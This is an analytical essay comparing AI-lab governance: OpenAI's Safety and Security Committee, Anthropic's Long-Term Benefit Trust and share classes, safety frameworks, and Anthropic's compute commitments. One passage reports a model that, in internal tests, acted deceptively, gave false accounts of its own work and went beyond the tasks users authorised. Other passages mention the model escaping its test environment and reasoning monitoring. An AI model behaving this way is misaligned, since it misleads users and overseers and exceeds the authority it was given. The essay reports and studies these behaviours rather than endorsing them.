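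The older framework also contains no specific safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI intended to write them before any model reached that level. When the company announced on 1 September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in hacking, it had not yet updated the framework. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was therefore improvising.

In OpenAI's defence, it had already paused many training and testing jobs that did not meet a stricter security standard and, on 18 August, promised to revise the framework. But the people choosing those safeguards also had a launch to prepare, a situation that rules written in advance should prevent. The revision had not appeared by early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has finished it since.

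### How often the committee has used its power

The best evidence that the SSC uses its authority is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Kolter told the court that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

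Kolter gave this evidence under oath, and two formal requests are more than most board committees can show. But he was describing his own committee's work, and the public still doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee had found. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays management can easily accept. If the committee stopped a major launch, that would be a better test of its authority.

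On 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned a major launch in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them first.

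Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek news report from Reporter.gr that relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, adds that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing demanding work without help. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily at obstacles.

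Press accounts attribute this decision to the company and do not mention the SSC. The committee may have asked for it in private, or management may have stopped the model before the committee had to. The latter would be the better outcome, since a veto works best when people prepare for it. It is also possible that the committee had little to do with the decision.

The decision is also weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI puts its mission first. Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Putting the mission first would be harder with a model that was very useful to paying customers and dangerous mainly to other people.

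Gupta reports in *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2, on 17 November. Disclosing whether the SSC reviewed that model before launch, and whether it imposed any conditions, would help outsiders, and OpenAI could do so without revealing technical secrets.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

Most criticism of OpenAI's structure concerns the people on its boards. When the coalition Not For Private Gain published its report in early September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The coalition's earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final terms a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission.

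The agreement with California required the appointment, within a year of the restructuring, of a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He also joined the SSC. He meets the requirement because he is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

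Christiano is unusually critical of the AI industry for an OpenAI board member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He stressed that he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety practices by joining, and asked people to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

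His appointment changes the SSC more than it changes the Foundation's board. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website on which critics grade the company, two of the Foundation's 11 directors serve only the Foundation. If the board decides by majority, it needs six votes to remove a PBC director, and at least four would have to come from that director's colleagues on the PBC's board. The critics also suspect that OpenAI timed the appointment to quiet criticism of its safety record. They may be right, but an appointment made for publicity can still add a capable critic to the committee.

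OpenAI does not appear to have answered the coalition point by point. When CalMatters asked in 2025 how OpenAI would protect the Foundation's independence, the company did not respond. When the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it argued that people who challenge prevailing assumptions make its governance stronger. That is a fair answer about the SSC, but it doesn't explain why nine people should sit on both boards.

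Some overlap between the boards can reasonably be defended, because directors who serve on both know the business well and have the same duty to the mission on safety questions in both roles. The conflict is sharpest when they have to decide whether something is a safety question. They must ignore the shareholders' interests if they decide it is, but may balance those interests against the mission if they call it an ordinary business matter, and their colleagues on the PBC's board will probably prefer the second choice.

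Directors' outside businesses add to the concern. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a large customer. Altman has personal stakes in several companies that do business with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, banks that buy OpenAI's products.

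The agreement requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's own board decides who qualifies. Stock exchange rules might not exclude many of these directors either, since the NYSE's limit on business dealings is loose for a company as large as BNY. The SSC's decisions would affect a customer's chief executive through his own company. He may want the newest model soon, though a bank also has good reason to want reliable models.

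### Staff and scope

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for them full-time. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and in September it still had no chief executive. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

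Taylor's description makes some sense, because the engineers who can make a model safe work for the PBC, and a second safety laboratory at the Foundation would duplicate their work. But checking a model's safety takes far fewer people than making it safe. Three or four analysts could read the full test results, talk to staff who disagreed with a recommendation, and tell the committee what the summary left out. Without them, the committee depends on briefings from the managers whose decisions it reviews.

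The Foundation can get staff for the committee without anyone's permission. Under the agreement, the PBC must provide the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably requests, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute about what is reasonable. If the committee does lack staff, that is therefore a choice by the Foundation's directors. Employees on loan from the PBC would eventually have to return to it, so the committee should hire at least some of its analysts itself.

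The committee also depends on employees being willing to tell it about risks. In October 2026, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the SSC and two advisory bodies. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They give only their own side of the dispute, but the committee should still want to know whether staff feel able to speak to it.

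Nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general knows exactly what the committee may decide. Its approval right covers PBC actions "relating to safety and security", and the details are in a contract that OpenAI has given to California's attorney general but not to the public. Several important decisions could fall on either side of the line:

- **Testing before release.** The committee's mandate covers model development, so it could arguably stop a dangerous experiment. But OpenAI may treat experiments as routine research that managers approve on their own.
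- **Model design.** Safety staff rely on reading a model's written reasoning to spot bad intentions. A cheaper design that hides this reasoning is both an engineering choice and a safety risk.
- **Customers.** Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which could affect safety without involving any new model.

The first of these matters most because the power to halt a release cannot prevent damage that a model does during testing. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee the investigation of the July attack, but it has not said whether the committee knew about earlier escapes from the test environment. If staff had told the committee about them, and its approval right covers testing, it could have suspended the tests.

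As a remedy, the coalition proposes publishing the contract. This seems right because a definition of "safety and security" should contain few trade secrets, and a public definition would make it harder to reclassify an awkward decision as an ordinary business matter.

### Reports to the public and the attorneys general

The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. This duty is stronger than usual, since most Delaware PBCs need not publish their reports. The agreement sets no date, but the first year ended by late October 2026. The first report had not appeared by early September, and the news has shown little sign of it since, so OpenAI may be late.

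A report on grants and medical breakthroughs would technically satisfy the agreement, but Not For Private Gain also asks when the SSC has demanded safeguards or delays, how the company tells the committee about incidents, what staff the committee has, and how directors on both boards handle conflicts. OpenAI could answer most of these questions in a few pages, and the answers would either support or weaken Kolter's testimony.

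The attorneys general can see more than the public can. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available to meet him every quarter. The Foundation must also give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission, and advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. He can take a dispute over the agreement to a court in San Francisco. The public cannot, so the arrangement depends heavily on two elected officials and their successors.

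The meetings do not seem to have given Bonta, the California Attorney General, all the information he wanted. On 16 November 2026 he sued the Foundation and the PBC over the July attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. He also alleges that it broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

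These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how they portray the company. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has worked constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta based the suit on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances rather than on the 2025 agreement, perhaps because violations of those laws are easier to prove. To enforce the mission-only rule, he would have to show what directors were thinking about when they made or failed to make a safety decision. He can show that OpenAI misled people by comparing its public promises with what its staff did. The Preparedness Framework could therefore matter in court even though SB 53 does not enforce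 it.

Bonta also named the Foundation as a defendant, treating the nonprofit as responsible for the business it controls. If he wins, the court could order changes that the SSC already had the power to demand.

### A planned share listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 and plans to list in 2027 but has not set a date, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). NTV also relays reports that the company's revenue was about 20% below its internal target for the end of 2026. In December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that a public company's business figures face more scrutiny and that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months.

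A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. New investors could buy ordinary shares while the Foundation kept the Class N shares, which carry all the votes on directors. Stock exchange rules would then excuse OpenAI, like SpaceX, from having a majority of independent directors, but its agreement with California would still require one. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the SSC's contract will both remain in force after the listing.

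New shareholders who lost money because of a halted release would find it hard to challenge the decision in court, because the PBC's charter forbids its directors to consider shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. This mission-only rule might help safety campaigners more, since they could buy shares and ask a judge to enforce it. However, a court might treat the rule as part of the directors' balancing duty and require the campaigners to own $2 million of stock before suing.

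A listing should also make the structure easier to examine. American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose who controls it and to file its most important contracts. OpenAI would have to describe the Foundation's rights in its prospectus and might have to publish the contract that defines the SSC's powers.

The greater danger is that the Foundation gives up some of its rights voluntarily. Investors may pay more for shares in a company whose releases a nonprofit can't stop, and OpenAI expects to need a lot of money for computing power. The Foundation could agree to weaken its rights after giving Bonta notice, and he would have to go to court if he objected. Nine of the 11 people who would vote on the change are also directors of the company.

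## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the directors

The founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, left OpenAI in 2020 and tried to protect the new company's mission through the way its directors are chosen. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board, which supervises management in the usual way. Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can stop a release from outside the business.

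### How the trust is meant to work

When Anthropic published the plan in 2023, it said it expected the trustees to focus on extreme events rather than intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a rival might launch first. A director could lose their seat for letting management skip those tests, but need not fear that investors will vote them out for supporting an expensive delay.

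The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders, as Anthropic explained when it announced a new trustee. The company must tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares. The trustees can't forbid either, but the notice gives them time to talk to the directors they chose or to replace those directors.

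Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described the trust as able to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and then three. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. Its October *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the American public, described five classes of stock. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, kept the same terms.

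| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Full |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
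| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. An investor who bought a tenth of all Class A shares would cast just under 5% of the votes on these matters. The founders also own Class A shares, so their total voting power is higher than 50.1%. They hold about 1.7 billion of these shares, based on the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or roughly twice the 825 million in the public offering.

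The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and five colleagues. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if they can't form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This in effect leaves the decision to the Class A holders. For example, if three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 70% of Class A votes are in favour, then 70% of the Class F votes also count in favour and the proposal passes.

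### Replacing a director

The trustees can remove a director they elected and elect someone else without the consent of the founders, the board or any other shareholder. They could do this if, for example, they concluded that the director had stopped asking hard questions about safety tests.

The founders choose who fills the other seats, because the Class F share carries more votes than all the Class A shares combined. In early October, before the listing, Dario and Daniela Amodei held two of those seats and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected, held the third, according to loops. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House.

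The trust's fourth seat was empty because the trustees had not yet replaced Jay Kreps, who had resigned in May. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it hadn't. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. By leaving the seat empty for almost five months, the trustees had given up their majority in any dispute that split the board along those lines. Razavi might have sided with the trust's directors, but the trustees shouldn't have to count on that.

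The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The trustees would have to elect directors willing to do it, and those directors would need a majority of the board. Employees and investors would also have to accept the decision, which they didn't when OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive in 2023.

### Selling the company

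Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs approval from the board and then from shareholders with a majority of the votes. Suppose a large technology company offers to buy Anthropic and plans to close its safety research. If all four of the trust's board seats were filled, the trust's directors could block the merger, although the trustees themselves would have no vote on it. If the directors approved it, any four founders could still defeat it with the Class F share.

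Hostile buyers sometimes bypass the board by offering to buy shares directly from shareholders. At Anthropic, a buyer who acquired every Class A share would get at most 49.9% of the votes on general matters and no influence over the trust's seats. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors its structure could make unwanted mergers and share offers harder. The structure protects the mission from a careless buyer, but also management from a buyer who would run the company better.

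### Changing or abolishing the trust

Founders and employees may together be able to overrule the trust, though the exact threshold is hard to determine. In 2023, Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to have the trustees' agreement. But it also described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without that agreement. Anthropic said it included these because people rarely get something like this right on the first try. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

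Anthropic gave no percentages. loops found no override in the charter that applied before the listing. That charter required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. loops inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. His list of main points doesn't state a threshold either. His conclusion fits the description of Class E shares, which vote only on "certain limited matters", since the trust's future could easily be one of them. His conclusion also implies that the founders can't overrule the trust alone, so the 50.1% that settles general matters would not be enough.

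If the threshold were two thirds of the votes on general matters, the founders would need only a third of the Class A votes in addition to Class F, and they own some Class A shares themselves. At 85%, they would need about 70%. But if employees vote separately, the founders' own shares would not help them win that vote.

An employee vote is a better safeguard than a vote of outside investors, because many employees joined Anthropic for its mission. But in 2023 most of OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman against the board that had dismissed him. If Anthropic's trustees replaced directors to restrain the founders, its employees might also side with the founders, and many would have money at stake. The trust could then lose its power in the kind of crisis it was supposed to handle.

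Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone who isn't bound by its mission. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

### When the founders leave

According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in Founder LLC. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, gives a longer timetable, in which Anthropic takes back the share without payment only after a further 450 days. On that timetable, the founders' special vote could last about 18 months after their number fell below three.

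The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would continue to elect most of the directors while Class A holders elected the rest. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL. Companies once used such staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers. At Anthropic, they would add little protection while the trust chose most of the board, but they would matter more if the trust lost that power.

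Until then, the founders' votes don't depend on how much stock they own. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over Class F, and each founder has pledged to give away 80%. A founder who gives away that much would gain less from a reckless launch but also lose less from a bad decision.

### The board's committees

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", a status that usually applies when one owner holds most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the board, although it has no financial interest in the company. Controlled companies are exempt from some rules on independent directors.

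Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, according to KSL. At most companies this committee looks for new directors and reviews the board's performance, and an executive has an interest in influencing both. The trust limits this problem because its trustees make the final choice for the board seats it controls.

Nasdaq still requires an independent audit committee, which is the natural place to oversee financial exposure. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither is an executive, so this committee is the obvious one for Anthropic to designate under the White House Accord.

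The trust chose both members, as its designers would presumably want, but neither is an AI researcher. Narasimhan has useful experience running a company that must show regulators that its products are safe before selling them. Zico Kolter, the machine learning professor who chairs the SSC, would probably notice if an important test were missing, but Narasimhan and Liddell may not, so they should have their own technical adviser.

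### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Much of what the directors know about model risks comes from staff who carry out the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Version 3.0, a rewrite of the policy, took effect on 24 February 2026.

A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, decides how to interpret it and, with the chief executive, makes the main judgments about whether the risks are acceptable. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and one of the seven founders.

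Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers what its models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. The board and the trust receive the reports, and outside reviewers sometimes examine a version with few redactions. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its planned safety work.

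Employees can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the officer, and complaints about the officer go to a director. The officer must tell the board about serious breaches. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

For example, a tester might discover that a team released a model after running six of the eight tests it had promised. She tells the officer, who finds that the missing tests concerned biological weapons and informs the board. The directors can order management to withdraw the model until staff finish the tests. If the directors do nothing, the trustees can replace them. But the trustees can't withdraw the model themselves, and they may not hear about the breach unless the officer or a director tells them.

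Kaplan's research role and shareholding make him a less independent officer. As chief science officer, he helps lead the research whose risks he has to judge, while the European Union's Code of Practice calls for an executive who monitors risk and does not run research. He also owned about 242 million Class A shares in September 2026, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. He has pledged to give most of his stake away, and as a founder he can stop a launch more easily than a mid-level manager could. But an officer from outside research with a smaller stake would be a more convincing check.

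### The end of the promise to pause

Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models beyond certain capability levels unless it had matching safeguards, and to pause if it did not. Version 2 did say that Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another frontier developer passed one of these levels without equivalent measures. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to a delay only if it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. It also separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt alone from those it recommends for the whole industry.

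Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. The careful developer would also fall behind in safety research, which depends on access to the most capable models. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Chris Painter of METR, the outside evaluator, saw the change as a sign that risk assessment methods were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

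Another problem is that Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and it may rarely have one. Mowshowitz thinks its models did poorly relative to competitors' in the third quarter of 2026. If he is right, the new commitment probably would not have required any delay in those months, however dangerous the models were.

The rewrite also reduced Anthropic's legal risk, though that may not have been the motive. Under California's SB 53, a developer that broke a promise to pause could face a penalty, and its directors could face an oversight claim.

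Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His call is consistent with version 3.0, because he wanted the industry to act together. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down alone, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. He says Anthropic also told investors that it will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI.

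Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but any developer can make it, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic could at least have promised to pause if specific rivals did the same, and described how it would check that they had.

The change is also a test of the trust. The policy required the board to approve the change and consult the trustees, and no director or trustee seems to have objected in public. They may have found the argument persuasive, but outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed after a hard debate or deferred to management. A short public statement of the trustees' reasons would have helped.

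### The case for the trust and the objections

The trust's designers, who had help from John Morley of Yale Law School and other legal scholars, started from the members of the public who might suffer from a dangerous model but, unlike customers and suppliers, have no contract with Anthropic and cannot negotiate terms. Anthropic explained that ordinary company law makes directors answer to shareholders, who elect and remove them, can sue them, and often pay them in stock. Directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public's interests, but the public has none of these powers over them.

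The trust changes who elects and removes most of the directors. It does not give the public a right to sue or, by itself, stop directors from owning stock. In 2023, Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment that it was not ready to offer as "an example to emulate".

One objection is that the trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic's board picked the first five for one-year terms, and the trustees have elected new ones since. No court, government or public body has a say in the choice. This keeps out investors and founders, who would have their own interests, but it also lets a weak group of trustees appoint more people like themselves.

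Only one of the first five trustees was still serving in October 2026: the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation. The other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty. Paul Christiano, one of the first five, has since joined OpenAI's SSC.

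Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair. Trustees need to recognise a director who asks the right questions about a test, but they don't need to understand every test themselves. Anthropic's description of the trust includes expertise in AI safety, so the trustees could fill the empty seat with someone who has it.

Another objection is that the trust neither runs the company day to day nor sets strategy in the board's place, as Libnanews notes. The designers intended this, and part-time trustees would probably run a technology company badly. But because the trustees are far from the work, they depend on directors and executives, the people they are supposed to hold to account, to tell them what is going wrong.

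Protos also considers the seven founders a worryingly small group to control most shareholder votes. Anthropic's answer, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Sharing control among seven people is safer than giving it to one, as Meta and SpaceX do. But these seven have worked together for years, and five of them aren't on the board, so the other directors can't easily question them as equals.

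Protecting the founders from shareholders does not always serve the public. The Straits Times points out that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to warn it about the issue at annual meetings. Anthropic's shareholders could make similar proposals, but they could not pass one against the founders' wishes.

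Secrecy makes all these objections harder to answer. In October, loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trust can appoint. Publishing both would let readers see how independent the trust is without revealing anything about Anthropic's technology.

### Appointing directors or vetoing releases

The power to appoint directors is too slow a check when a dangerous release is only days away. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday, and a test on Tuesday shows that it can break into hospital computer systems. At OpenAI, the SSC could halt the release until staff added a safeguard. At Anthropic, the trustees could urge the directors they elected to act. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but the new directors would have to understand the problem and win a vote before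 Friday.

The trust is much better suited than the SSC to problems that build up over years. The directors it elects can vote on the safety budget, the choice of chief executive, a military contract or the speed of expansion, whether or not anyone classifies these as safety questions. The SSC has to show that a decision falls under "safety and security", and it may see a model only shortly before launch.

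A veto is also easier to use over minor concerns than the power to remove a director. The SSC can ask for two more weeks of tests without accusing anyone of bad faith. Removing a director is public and embarrassing, so trustees will probably tolerate many small failures before they do it. However, outsiders can see whom the trust appoints, whereas the SSC's two formal requests for delay became public only because Kolter testified in court.

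On safety questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, while Anthropic's must also weigh shareholders' interests, even on the riskiest release. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its board may not side with them when their interests conflict with the mission. The board could also side with them, so the directors' character and the trustees' judgment in choosing them matter more at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

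The OpenAI Foundation formally has more power than Anthropic's trust, because it appoints all the directors of OpenAI's business and holds a veto. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the business's board, so they would have to vote to remove themselves or their colleagues. None of Anthropic's trustees was an Anthropic director in October 2026, so they could replace a failing director with far less awkwardness.

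Anthropic could combine the two powers without giving the trustees any role in operations. Its board could let the safety and risk committee halt a release, and reserve the committee's seats for directors elected by the trust. Management would lose some control over launch dates, which is expensive for a company with large computing bills, but the trustees would choose the people who could halt a release.

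## Financial exposure: what boards approve and what can go wrong

According to Observer, Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases by 10 November 2026, shortly before it listed its shares. Nearly all of this was for computing power and infrastructure. Commitments like these affect safety decisions, because a developer that holds back a model still has to pay for its computers and can less easily afford to give up the revenue.

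### From business case to board vote

A large AI purchase normally starts with a business case from the executives who want it. At an AI developer, the case should cover how much compute the company needs, when it will arrive, what it will cost each month, what revenue it should support and how the company could get out of the contract. The revenue forecast deserves the most scrutiny because the rest of the case depends on it and the executives who wrote it want the purchase approved.

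Finance staff then repeat the calculation with worse assumptions. For example, a developer's managers might want a five-year contract at $200 million a month. They expect revenue of $600 million a month when payments begin, so the contract would take a third of it. If revenue reaches only $400 million, the contract would take half. Finance staff should also add the new contract to the existing ones, since several purchases that each look affordable may be unaffordable together.

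The audit committee, or a finance committee if the company has one, reviews the case before the full board votes. It should read the finance staff's objections in their own words. It also asks how the contract will appear in the accounts and whether the supplier has other ties to the company.

The board's approval should set a monthly ceiling and name the changes that require another vote, because a deal can grow quickly after it is signed. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, several amendments had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion. A board that approved only the first version and left amendments to management would not have voted on most of that amount.

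### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that the SpaceX contract costs about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. At $9.3 billion a quarter, the contract would equal about 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $16.96 billion according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

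| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | Share that SpaceX would take |
|---|---|
| $11.9 billion (30% below the third quarter) | 78% |
| $17.0 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 55% |
| $24.9 billion (47% above the third quarter) | 37% |

These percentages compare payments and revenue from different periods. The revenue is from July to September 2026, while the first full quarter at the full price starts in January 2027. Revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, and the last row assumes one more increase of that size. The table is therefore a stress test, not a forecast of what Anthropic will pay.

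The $120.5 billion that Anthropic could pay SpaceX for compute is also a maximum. Anthropic can't cancel before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, but after that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) estimates that the earliest exits would be at the end of April and the end of June. From December to those dates, Anthropic would owe $15.5 billion to $21.7 billion, depending on how the monthly fee is split between the agreements.

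The right to leave protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX has the same right, and its AI business makes Grok, a competitor to Claude. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite. SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue if it did. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. A finance committee might welcome the short notice period, but a risk committee should ask where Claude would run if SpaceX gave notice.

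### How $417 billion became $900 billion

Over about two weeks, press reports put Anthropic's commitments at $417 billion, about $800 billion and $900.9 billion. The figures differ mostly because the reports counted different things.

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the $417 billion covers future leases of compute and infrastructure. These agreements start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). A lease gives the company control of particular equipment or buildings, whereas under a cloud contract a supplier runs the computers and sells their use. Cloud contracts usually appear in a different part of the accounts from leases.

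Outsiders calculated the figures near $800 billion by adding up the contracts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that MarketWatch's total of $807 billion combined firm commitments with spending that might never happen. Adding the four largest service contracts to the leases gives nearly the same total.

| Commitment | Billions of dollars |
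|---|---|
| Future leases | 417.0 |
| SpaceX (maximum) | 120.5 |
| Google (maximum) | 114.5 |
| Amazon (minimum) | 110.0 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 |
| Total | 793.4 |

This reconstruction uses published amounts and would double-count some money if the $417 billion already includes part of a service contract, but it probably explains most of the gap.

Anthropic gave its own total when it amended its prospectus on 2 November. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) puts this at $895.4 billion. About $320 billion of that was purchase commitments, so leases made up most of the rest. The total rose to $900.9 billion eight days later. Neither figure includes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements without fixed amounts.

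Directors need to know how much of any spending total the company must pay whatever happens. In September, when Anthropic's plan stood at $518 billion, the company said that about 80% of it either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use (CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). For example, if Anthropic uses less of Google's capacity than it promised to, "we must pay Google the difference". A board paper should therefore separate fixed payments, cancellable payments and arrangements without a price.

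### Why most of the loss cost no cash

Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion. But $72.4 billion of the loss was a change in the value of convertible notes and similar securities, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

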